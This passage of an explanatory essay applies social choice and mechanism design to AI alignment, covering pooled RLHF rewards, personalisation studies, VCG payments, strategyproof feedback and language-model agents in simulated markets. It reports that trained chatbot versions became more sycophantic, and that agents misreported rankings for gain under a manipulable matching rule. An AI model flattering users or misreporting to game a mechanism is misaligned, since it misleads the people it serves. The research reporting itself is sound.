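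*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the compared answers and the base model's own. With a cap on reward scores, distortion in a representative case grows roughly like η × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the base model produces it. A twentyfold difference gives a B of only about 3. When the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers can come close to such a match by collecting comparisons of answers sampled from the base model.

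### Other ways to combine the raters

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Borda order, given unlimited data and unrestricted scores | Near-copies can change the winner |
| Weighted comparisons | Near-copies have little effect | Needs a measure of similarity |
| Evenly spread comparisons | Linear rewards respect unanimity | Hard to arrange; majorities can still lose |
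| Nash learning | Lowest possible worst-case distortion | Training against a moving opponent; a bare majority can decide everything |
| Maximin | The worst-off group does as well as possible | Needs groups and comparable scores |
| Separate models | Each group or user gets its own objective | Less data for each; disagreement remains within groups |

**Nash learning** doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other allowed policy. For a fixed list of answers, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so A would win against B and B′. If instead A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30 and C beats A by 60 to 40, the lottery picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Adding exact copies of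 an answer doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can.

The proof of its distortion limit is short. Let u be the average utility of the Nash policy and u* that of the best allowed policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of their comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues show that its win rate is at most

½ + η × (u/4 − ℓ × u*), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η

The bracket therefore can't be negative, so u*/u is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower limit above. The result holds for any base model and any KL limit, but it protects only average utility, not the utility of any particular person. In practice, developers approximate the Nash policy by training a model against versions of itself.

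**Maximin** methods such as MaxMin-RLHF train the language model to raise the score of the group whose average is lowest. In the earlier example with 20 and 80 raters, maximin would give the minority's favourite answer 9% of the time, so that everyone expects a utility of 0.09. Always giving the minority's favourite would raise the average to 0.20, but the other 80 raters would get a utility of 0. As with any use of maximin, the groups' scores have to be on the same scale.

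Objectives that favour equality need more information than a single comparison from each rater. A 50–50 vote could come from indifferent people or from two opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish these populations under certain conditions. If people judge similar pairs twice, the indifferent ones will often contradict themselves, while committed ones rarely will. How long a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

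Methods that train **separate models** usually start by sorting raters into groups, by demographics or by their choices. Halpern and other researchers have avoided this step by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the raters' split. For A and B, the set could be one model that favours A, weighted at 60%, and another that favours B, weighted at 40%. A chatbot could then show both answers, ask the user to choose, or alternate between them. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to physical control tasks, learning a few shared directions of preference from anonymous raters.

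A small set of models can still misrepresent the raters. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) defines three standards for representing many people by a few rankings. One of them, which concerns pairs of options, cannot be guaranteed in general, but it can be when preferences follow a simple pattern, as the councillors' preferences over closing times do.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how pooling affects particular people and groups, and shows that several of these objectives are different choices from the same set of possible effects. Raters can also misreport their preferences to influence the result, which is a problem for all of these methods.

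### Experiments with real raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Raters chose different points on a five-point scale in 85.3% of cases, though this overstates serious conflict because it includes pairs who chose neighbouring points. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women. But agreement within groups was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a separate model for each group would still have to combine ratings from people who disagree.

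They then trained models on the same ratings in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority view. This suggests the Copeland step discards useful information, although keeping every rating also provided more training examples, with about three ratings per answer instead of one label.

The best test of personalisation is by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. Three used a small model, and the one with a description of the user in its prompt used either the same small model or a larger one. These are the shares of first choices after one answer, where chance would give 25%, and the later ratings on a 100-point scale:

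| Version | First choice | Rating compared with base |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the user's own ratings as well as everyone's | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from pooled training. The personalised version was the first choice more often than the pooled one, but the difference was borderline statistically significant. Length explains part of the results, since the trained versions wrote longer answers and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the personalised version kept a clear advantage over the base model, but the pooled version's advantage shrank greatly.

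Both trained versions were also more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend. Users rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the traits may be bad for them in the long run.

Simulated users would be cheaper than real ones. In the same study, GPT-4o simulated each participant. When it held its own conversations, it reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions almost exactly. But it identified each participant's favourite only 40% of the time, even when it read their real conversations, while participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time.

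### Gathering public preferences

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The models' answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to a prompt, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised that share to 60%.

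This may be one reason personalisation added so little in PRISM-X. The original ratings were of answers from 21 models in ordinary conversations, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods couldn't learn these differences in values from that dataset.

Meta used the more varied answers to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can see how opinions differ. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) instead used public input to write general principles for training a language model. Neither project shows how much public preferences influence the models that companies release.

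### When one pooled score is enough

A single score costs developers little money, gives them one model to test and doesn't require them to sort people into groups or keep a profile of each user. It works well when raters mostly agree, as they might about whether a summary is accurate. Even when they disagree, the Borda rule tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable. PRISM-X found that most of the benefit came from pooled training, and *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually fail merely because users differ. Personalised models also risk reinforcing what each user already believes.

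The case for pooling ratings is weaker when a substantial minority wants something different and could have it without affecting anyone else. For example, a chatbot can give a secular answer to one grieving user and a religious answer to another. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a split vote may mean both answers are acceptable, in which case training towards one discards a good answer. A developer can keep the pooled score for most prompts and offer users a choice where large groups of raters consistently disagree, provided the data record who made each comparison.

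## Getting truthful reports from people with a stake in the result

So far, the town's nine profit figures have come from a forecaster who doesn't care where the stalls go. The stallholders probably know their own profits best, but their stake in the result may give them a reason to misreport. The same problem arises when the raters who train a language model want it to behave in a particular way.

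### What more data can't fix

Private information is something that one participant knows and the others can't observe, such as what A would earn at North. Asking more shoppers what they spend brings the average closer to the truth, but asking A repeatedly may not help, because A can give the same false figure every time. Data that A doesn't control would help. For example, the town could put A at North for a month and count the takings, but each trial ties up a pitch, and A can put in extra effort while the town is watching.

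Suppose the town asks each stallholder for their daily profit at each of the three sites and picks the assignment with the highest reported total. If A reports $800 for North instead of $600, the assignment with A at North, B at South and C at East has a reported total of $1,400, which beats the true best assignment's $1,350. A gets North and earns $100 a day more, B earns $250 less, and the true total falls to $1,200. A better optimiser wouldn't help, because this assignment is already optimal for the reported profits.

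Jordan argues that this kind of uncertainty calls for a mechanism, a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome and sometimes into payments. Mechanism design studies how to choose such rules so that people who pursue their own interests bring about the result the designer wants. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes the field as unusual within economics for its engineering perspective. A mechanism is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others report.

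The lecture slides *Mechanism design* state the revelation principle, which lets designers concentrate on truthful mechanisms. If a mechanism produces certain outcomes when people behave strategically, another produces the same outcomes when they tell the truth. For example, if every stall's best strategy under some rule is to overstate its profits by a third, the town can collect true figures and add the third itself.

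### Charging each stall for what it costs the others

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey showed how a pricing rule can remove bidders' reason to lie about what an item is worth to them. In his auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who bids 10 against a rival's 8 pays 8, and would also have paid 8 after bidding 9 or 50. Bidders' own bids determine whether they win but not what they pay, so their best bid is what the item is worth to them.

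Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe the general version, which also draws on work by Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest reported total and charges each participant

payment = best total for the others if this participant were absent − total for the others in the chosen outcome

With truthful reports, the daily payments in the stall market are:

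| Stall and pitch | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Profit after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at South | $900 | $850 | $50 | $450 |
| B at North | $950 | $800 | $150 | $400 |
| C at East | $1,050 | $1,050 | $0 | $300 |

If A stayed away, C could move from East to South and earn $50 more, so A pays $50. C pays nothing because neither A nor B wants East.

Now suppose A again reports $800 for North. B and C together earn $600 instead of the $900 they could earn without A, so A pays $300. That leaves A with $600 − $300 = $300, compared with $450 for telling the truth.

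The lie costs A $150, exactly as much as it takes off the true total. After the payment, A has

A's true profit + the others' reported profits − $900

A can't influence the $900, because it depends only on what B and C report. The rest is the total that the town maximises, except that the town uses A's reported profit instead of its true profit. A therefore does best by reporting the true figures and letting the town find the maximum. This holds whatever B and C report, even if they lie.

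Ausubel and Milgrom also prove that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only mechanism of this kind in which truth-telling is always a best strategy, the outcome always has the highest total value, and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything. A town that wants all three properties therefore has to accept these prices.

### Where VCG payments go wrong

The payments add up to $200 a day, and the town can't return the money in equal shares. If A reported $720 for North, the assignment would stay the same, but B's payment would rise from $150 to $270 and A's share of the refund would rise by $40. The town has to spend the money on something that doesn't reward the stalls for their reports.

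Strategyproofness also only protects against people who lie on their own. If A lowers its report for North to $500, the assignment and A's own payment don't change, but B pays $100 instead of $150. B could secretly give A part of the $50 it saves.

Ausubel and Milgrom describe worse problems in auctions where a bidder wants a package. Suppose a government is selling two radio licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair but nothing for a single licence, and two others would each pay $2 billion for one. VCG gives the licences to those two for free, because removing either of them wouldn't increase the total value the remaining bidders could get. If the two valued a licence at only $0.5 billion each, the bidder who wants the pair should win. But the two could still bid $2 billion each and get the licences for free. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names.

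These problems disappear when the items are substitutes for every bidder, as when each stall needs only one pitch. Ausubel and Milgrom still consider the risk of low revenue a decisive objection to VCG for most practical purposes, and call real applications "rare at best". One exception was Facebook, which was using a VCG auction to sell advertising in 2014.

Trade between a buyer and a seller creates the opposite problem, a deficit. Suppose a stallholder values a pitch at $4 a day and a newcomer values it at $10. Under VCG the newcomer pays $4 and the stallholder receives $10, so someone else has to provide the other $6. The slides cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no mechanism can simultaneously ensure that trade happens exactly when the buyer values the item more, pass the buyer's full payment to the seller, make honesty an equilibrium and leave neither side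 expecting to lose by taking part.

### Choosing without payments

In *Mechanism design with money*, Kandasamy gives kidney exchange as a case where law or ethics rules out payments, and notes that payments are sometimes merely impractical. Without payments, designers are constrained by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The theorem applies to rules that pick one winner from people's rankings, when people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

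The residents' vote shows how the Borda rule can reward untruthful rankings. Y won by 149 points to X's 102, although 51 of the 100 residents preferred X. Each of the 51 can take a point from Y by moving it from second place to last. If 47 of them do this, X and Y tie at 102, and if 48 do, X wins.

A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, and so are some rules for preferences that follow a known pattern. For example, the councillors who wanted the market to close at 2, 4 and 6 o'clock settled on the middle time. The councillor who wants 6 can't change that by asking for 9. If the council used the average, asking for 9 would move the closing time from 4 to 5.

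Matching people to places is another case where partial protection is possible. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for this called deferred acceptance. Suppose three doctors and three hospitals have these preferences, and the third hospital, Lake, accepts anyone:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | City | Hill | Lake |
| Lee | Hill | City | Lake |
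| Mia | City | Hill | Lake |
| City | Lee | Kim | Mia |
| Hill | Kim | Lee | Mia |

Each doctor applies to their first choice. A hospital provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. Kim and Mia both apply to City, which keeps Kim. Mia applies to Hill, which prefers to keep Lee, so Mia ends up at Lake. The result is stable, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, so no pair has a motive to make a side deal.

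No doctor can gain by lying, because an early rejection never makes a doctor lose a place further down the list. But a hospital can. If City pretends to prefer Mia to Kim, it rejects Kim, who applies to Hill. Hill then drops Lee, who applies to City, and City gets its true first choice. Kim and Lee both end up with their second choices. No rule that always produces a stable match can remove the incentive to lie for both sides, so a designer should usually let the side with less experience or more at stake make the applications.

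The doctors' protection also depends on how many choices the form allows. If it allowed only two, Mia would list City and Hill honestly and end up with no job. Stability also doesn't guarantee a high total value. If the town ranked the stalls in the same order for every pitch, deferred acceptance would give the same result as letting the stalls choose in turn, which earned anything from $900 to $1,350.

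### Raters who want to steer a model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training language models. Each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features and compares pairs of answers with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A dishonest rater answers every comparison as a person with different weights would. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value to the raters.

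One of their examples involves two raters and two answers. Call the features detail and humour:

| Answer | Detail | Humour | Value to rater 1, who wants detail | Value to rater 2, who wants humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

With honest reports, the first answer wins by 1 to 0.75 in total value. If rater 1 pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the first answer appears to be worth 0 to them, and the second wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under one existing method.

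They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average value, however much data it has. The proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof vote must either follow a dictator or choose between two fixed answers. Suppose one of ten raters is the dictator and values one answer at 1 and another at 0.99, while the other nine value them at 0 and 1. The dictator's favourite wins with an average value of 0.1, although the other answer would have averaged almost 1.

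This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a way to avoid it. Their method estimates each rater's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. If three raters give humour weights of 0, 1 and 2, the third can't raise the median by claiming 10. If the model can adjust each feature independently, as the method assumes, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater.

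The bound on the loss in average value is less reassuring because it includes the term k√(d/n). With k = 100 raters and d = 10 features, bringing that term below 1 takes about n = 100,000 comparisons from each rater, ignoring constants. The real loss may be far smaller than the bound. The median also has to be close to the average, which it isn't if a few raters care much more than the rest. For example, with weights of 0, 0 and 9, the median is 0 but the average is 3.

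*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* arrives at a simpler strategyproof rule, random dictatorship. For each prompt, the system draws one person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and answers as that person would want. A person's report matters only when the system draws that person, and in that case a truthful report gets them the best result. Developers don't need a separate model for each person, because one model that varies its answers can have the same average effect on each person as separate models would.

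Ordinary pooled training is close to this rule. It has the same average effect as a random dictatorship if raters judge consistently and all label the same mix of prompts, and if the training prompts match those in use. This holds for a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities its fitted scores imply, but not for one that developers push to always give the highest-scoring answer.

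Random dictatorship is strategyproof in this setting, but so is a separate majority vote on each prompt, because the paper assumes that each person's value is a weighted sum of features. The classic theorems leave random dictatorship as the sole option only when a wider range of preferences is possible.

Random dictatorship ignores how much people care. Suppose nine people value one answer at 0.1 and another at 0, while the tenth values the first at 0 and the second at 10. Random dictatorship picks the first answer 90% of the time, so the total value averages 1.81. Always picking the second would give 10, and tossing a coin would average 5.45. The paper proves that the loss relative to the best policy can be arbitrarily large. On real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because such lopsided disagreements didn't arise.

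### Making sellers bet on their own products

Sometimes the private information is about quality, which the designer can test. Suppose a town licenses new food products after a tasting trial that 5% of bad products pass by luck. A licence is worth $100, so a seller who knows the product is bad expects to gain 0.05 × $100 = $5 from applying, before the cost of the trial. If the trial costs the seller $10, the seller won't apply, because applying loses $5 on average, but at $2 the seller will apply and gain $3 on average.

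The same test can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on who applies. Suppose 950 bad products and 50 good ones enter the trial, and bad ones pass 5% of the time and good ones 80%. About 48 bad products and 40 good ones get licences, so more than half the licences go to bad products. With the $10 fee, the makers of the 950 bad products don't apply.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for drug regulation, where the company's cost is the trial. A $10 million trial with a 5% false-pass rate deters a company with a useless drug if approval is worth $100 million, but not if it is worth $1 billion. Deterring the company in the second case would require a false-pass rate of at most 1%. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) credits Tetenov (2016) with the idea of basing the test's threshold on the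 cost of the trial and the benefit of approval.

Bates and colleagues let the reward grow with the evidence instead of depending only on whether the product passes, and call this a statistical contract. The seller pays C, picks a reward rule from a menu and receives a reward that depends on the data. Bad sellers can't profit on average if and only if every reward on the menu is C times an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the product is bad.

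For example, a product might count as bad if at most half of tasters prefer it to what is already on sale. The evidence starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 for each taster who prefers the new product and by 0.5 for each who doesn't. For a bad product, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the average evidence after ten tasters is also at most 1. If the fee is $10 and the licence lets the seller earn $10 times the evidence, the seller of a bad product can't expect to make a profit. If 80% of tasters prefer the product, the average multiplier is 1.3, and the seller can expect to earn 1.3¹⁰ × $10, or about $138.

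Real trials take time, so a seller might want to stop at a lucky moment. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to prevent the seller from gaining by this. The running evidence in the tasting example already has the required property, since its average for a bad product is at most 1 no matter when the seller stops.

The town can also pay in stages as evidence accumulates. If the product is bad, the evidence has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a. Paying $50 when the evidence first reaches 10 and another $100 when it first reaches 20 therefore costs at most $50/10 + $100/20 = $10 on average, which the fee covers.

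Statistical contracts deter only sellers who know or suspect that their product is bad. A seller who believes a useless product works will still apply and sometimes pass. The basic version assumes that sellers care only about average profit, though Shi et al. (2024) extend the error guarantees to sellers who dislike risk. A fee can also exclude good products with small markets. If a licence is worth $12 to a seller with an 80% chance of passing, a $10 fee exceeds the expected return of $9.60.

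### Learning the mechanism from data

Finding the auction that raises the most money is hard when there are several items, so researchers have begun to train neural networks to do it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this work and describes a method in which one network allocates the items and another sets the payments. Training raises the expected revenue on sample bidders while penalising regret, here meaning the most a bidder could gain by lying. These networks have reproduced the auction known to be best for a single item and outperformed strong alternatives in settings where the best auction is unknown.

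Measuring regret requires finding the best lie, and a search can miss it. In the town without payments, A's regret is $100, but A gets North only by reporting that it is worth more than $750. A search that only tried reports up to $740 would measure A's regret as zero. An and Du report this problem in learned auctions, which can look truthful in training and then fail against a more thorough search. Some designs build truthfulness into the network's structure, but they can represent fewer kinds of auction. Researchers can also prove that a trained network is truthful, though so far only in restricted settings.

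### When truthfulness is worth the price

Protection against lying is useful only if people would otherwise lie, and often they have little reason to. A rater who is one of thousands can hardly change a chatbot and may not care how it turns out. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* accepts that misreporting isn't a major issue for chatbots today, but expects it to matter more as algorithms make decisions with higher stakes. That seems right, and it is a reason not to give up much average value for strategyproof training now. That reason doesn't apply to the stall market, where the lie would earn A $30,000 over 300 market days.

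People also misreport when they have nothing to gain. In laboratory versions of Vickrey's auction, bidders often bid more than the item is worth to them. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied applicants to Israeli psychology programmes that used deferred acceptance. Many applicants ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding, although this could only hurt them. A strategyproof rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest data, and an organisation that adopts one should explain it and check the reports for obvious mistakes. Such a rule still ensures that people who don't know how to manipulate the system lose nothing by being honest.

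Payments raise a different objection. B would have to pay $150 of a $550 profit every day, and might reasonably ask why the town charges for a public square. Several researchers have designed VCG-style payments for raters, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical in real applications.

If the stallholders won't accept VCG payments, the town can ask for reports and check them later against actual sales. A stall that promised $800 at North and earns $600 could lose the pitch at the next review. This isn't strategyproof, since A still gains from overstating its sales until the review, and an honest stall could lose its pitch after a bad month. But it uses information the town will collect anyway.

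## When many decision systems act on one another

In the stall market, one office decides for everyone. Elsewhere, each driver, diner, shop or AI agent has its own way of deciding, and the result of each choice depends on what the others choose. Advice that is right for each user individually can then be bad for all of them if everyone follows it.

### One restaurant for everyone

*A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (Wadia, Dandi and Jordan, 2023) develops Jordan's example of a system that recommends the same restaurant to everybody. *Recommender Systems* (2012) had already discussed this problem under the name "crowd-avoidance".

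Suppose 100 people want dinner, and two restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell, have 50 seats each. Everyone would rate a meal at the Anchor 9. Half would rate the Bell 8, and half would rate it 2. A system that picks the best restaurant for each person separately sends all 100 to the Anchor. Fifty get a table and the other fifty get no dinner, so the ratings add up to 450.

Sending a random 50 people to the Bell raises the total to 450 + 250 = 700, while sending the 50 who like it raises the total to 850. Wadia and colleagues object to simple load balancing because the system often has no good basis for deciding who goes where. In the market they propose, diners briefly share their location and tastes, restaurants make offers (perhaps 10% off for arriving within fifteen minutes), and diners choose. People who rate the Bell 8 would come for a much smaller discount than people who rate it 2,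 so the system wouldn't need to know in advance who likes it.

Job recommenders can cause the same crowding. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) explains that ranking vacancies separately for each job seeker may send many people to the same vacancy, which changes everyone's chance of being hired. Limiting how often the system recommends each vacancy would help, although the paper's recommender doesn't do this. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites evidence that advice tools caused congestion in Chile's school choice system. Its method, which New York City has used for high school applications, accounts for each school's capacity and each student's chance of an offer.

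### Pigou's two roads

Crowding can persist even when everyone has perfect information. In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, a town's drivers choose between two roads every morning. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the short road takes 60 × x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing their own choice alone. As long as anyone uses the wide road, the short road is faster, so that driver gains by switching. In equilibrium everyone therefore takes the short road and needs 60 minutes. For any other split, the average time is

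(1 − x) × 60 + x × 60x = 60 × (1 − x + x²)

The average travel time is lowest when x is one half. Drivers on the short road then need 30 minutes and those on the wide road need 60, for an average of 45. No driver takes longer than in equilibrium, and half of them are much faster.

The price of anarchy measures how much people lose by choosing separately:

price of anarchy = average cost in the worst equilibrium / lowest possible average cost

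In this example, the ratio of the average travel time when drivers choose their own routes to the lowest possible average is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this ratio can't exceed 4/3 in any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. It can be far higher if congestion sets in suddenly. If the short road took 60 × x¹⁰ minutes, where x is the share of drivers using it, everyone would still use it and need 60 minutes, but keeping 21% of drivers off it would cut the average across all drivers to 17 minutes.

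Better forecasts don't solve this problem. *Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies players who predict changing conditions, such as the weather, before each choice. If the number of wrong predictions stays bounded, the paper's method guarantees results comparable to those for a game that never changes, including convergence to equilibrium. In Pigou's town, everyone still travels for 60 minutes at equilibrium.

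Systems that learn from one another may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Suppose one system chooses x to make x × y small, while another chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each system follows its own gradient in steps of 0.1, their distance from equilibrium grows by 64% over 100 steps. Wadia and colleagues describe the extragradient method as a remedy. Each system calculates a trial step, then uses the gradient there for its real step. In this example, the distance then shrinks by 39% over 100 steps.

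### Tolls, quotas and random advice

A toll makes drivers pay for the delay they cause. When half the drivers are on the short road, one more driver adds a total of 30 minutes to the others' journeys. If drivers value a minute at $0.20, the toll should be $6. The short road then takes 30 minutes and costs $6, which is as bad as 60 minutes on the wide road, so drivers split evenly. VCG payments likewise charge each participant for the loss they impose on others.

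The toll alone leaves drivers no better off, because each journey still takes the equivalent of 60 minutes once the toll is counted. The benefit is all in the revenue, which averages $3 per driver. If the town pays everyone $3, each journey becomes equivalent to 45 minutes. If some drivers are willing to pay more than others for the fast road, they will be the ones who use it, but they may be richer rather than in more of a hurry.

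A quota limits the short road to half the drivers, for instance by admitting odd and even number plates on alternate days. Everyone averages 45 minutes over two days and nobody pays. But access doesn't depend on urgency, so a driver with a hospital appointment may have to take the wide road. Letting drivers trade their days would help, but it would reintroduce payments.

An app can give random advice by tossing a coin for each driver. If everyone obeys, the average journey takes 45 minutes, but a driver sent to the wide road can save 30 minutes by ignoring the advice. Random advice works better when people have no reason to disobey. Suppose instead that the journey time on each road were 60 minutes multiplied by that road's share of drivers. An app that sent everyone to yesterday's faster road would jam a different road each day, and every journey would take 60 minutes. Coin tosses would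 cut that to 30 minutes, and no driver could gain by disobeying. Game theorists call advice with this property a correlated equilibrium.

Random advice is therefore a simple remedy when people only need to spread out, but it needs a toll or an enforceable quota to work when some of them have to accept a worse option, as in Pigou's town.

### Markets of language-model agents

Language-model agents can contact more sellers than a person has time for, so they might find better deals. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 assistants shopped for customers among 300 businesses, each with an agent of its own. The assistants searched, asked questions, received proposals and paid. A customer's utility was

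value × fit − price

where fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value was twice the usual price. If a meal usually costs $20, the right one at $18 is worth $40 − $18 = $22 to the customer. The same meal at a restaurant without the parking the customer needs is worth −$18.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare, the sum of all customers' utilities. With an ordinary text search, more results lowered welfare. In the restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 cut it by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. They also tended to accept the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time in a separate test with three proposals. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list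 leads assistants to contact unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accept.

These effect sizes are dated, because all the models are more than a year old and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. But newer models also miss joint gains. In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, negotiated over price and other terms in 160 tasks. Some terms could benefit both sides, such as a longer lease that both tenant and landlord prefer. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but on average their deals captured only 57% to 67% of the achievable joint gain. The average score fell from 36.4 out of 100 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. Three of the models accounted for most of that drop, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than two points.

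*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compares free negotiation with a fixed matching procedure. Each market had five applicants and five places, with GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash used for every participant. In some markets, the agents negotiated in messages for up to 30 rounds. In others, the applicants submitted rankings and the fixed procedure produced the match. The researchers ran each set-up 100 times.

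Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of runs in every set-up, while negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so in more than 60%. When applicants could choose whom to approach, the rate was usually below 70%, though it reached 99% or 100% in a few set-ups. Letting applicants pick in random order gave Pareto-efficient matches at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 46% for randomly paired negotiation. Pareto efficiency is a modest standard, though. Even the $900 assignment in the stall market meets it, because no stall can move to a better pitch without moving another to a worse one.

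Deferred acceptance is strategyproof, meaning that applicants can't gain by misreporting. Under this rule, 95% of the agents' rankings were truthful, compared with about 55% in a similar experiment with people. The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final at once, so honest applicants can lose out. There the agents often misreported and tended to gain by it, so designers can't count on agents to overlook a loophole that people might miss. Strategyproofness didn't guarantee honesty, though. Under top trading cycles, another strategyproof rule, the share of Gemini's rankings that were truthful was mostly between 70% and 90%. Agents were also slightly less honest when the prompt described a job market instead of a school.

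**What each agent knows.** A buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000 has to tell their own agent, but the seller's agent could use that figure to raise the price. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, a November 2026 study of ten models, varied such information while keeping everything else the same. In the trading game, two agents swapped goods. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and a matched pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least the seller's asking price. Agents learned either how the others ranked or exactly what everything was worth to them. These are some of the gains they achieved, as shares of the maximum:

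| Market and model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

More information can prevent trades. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40. If neither knows the other's exact figure, the buyer might bid $70 and the seller ask $50, and they trade at $60. If each knows the other's limit, the buyer may bid $45 and the seller ask $75, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of $40. In the study, exact values led sellers to ask for more with all ten models and buyers to bid less with nine.

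Information helped more when good trades were hard to find. With ten kinds of goods to swap instead of two, exact values raised the gains of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. The study's error margins cover differences between markets but not variation between repeated runs, so small differences may not be real, though the auction losses of 30 points or more are much too large to dismiss for that reason.

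### High prices without an agreement

Sellers who meet repeatedly can also learn to keep prices high. Suppose two cafés each charge either $5 or $7 for lunch. These are one café's daily profits:

| | Rival charges $5 | Rival charges $7 |
|---|---|---|
| It charges $5 | $100 | $220 |
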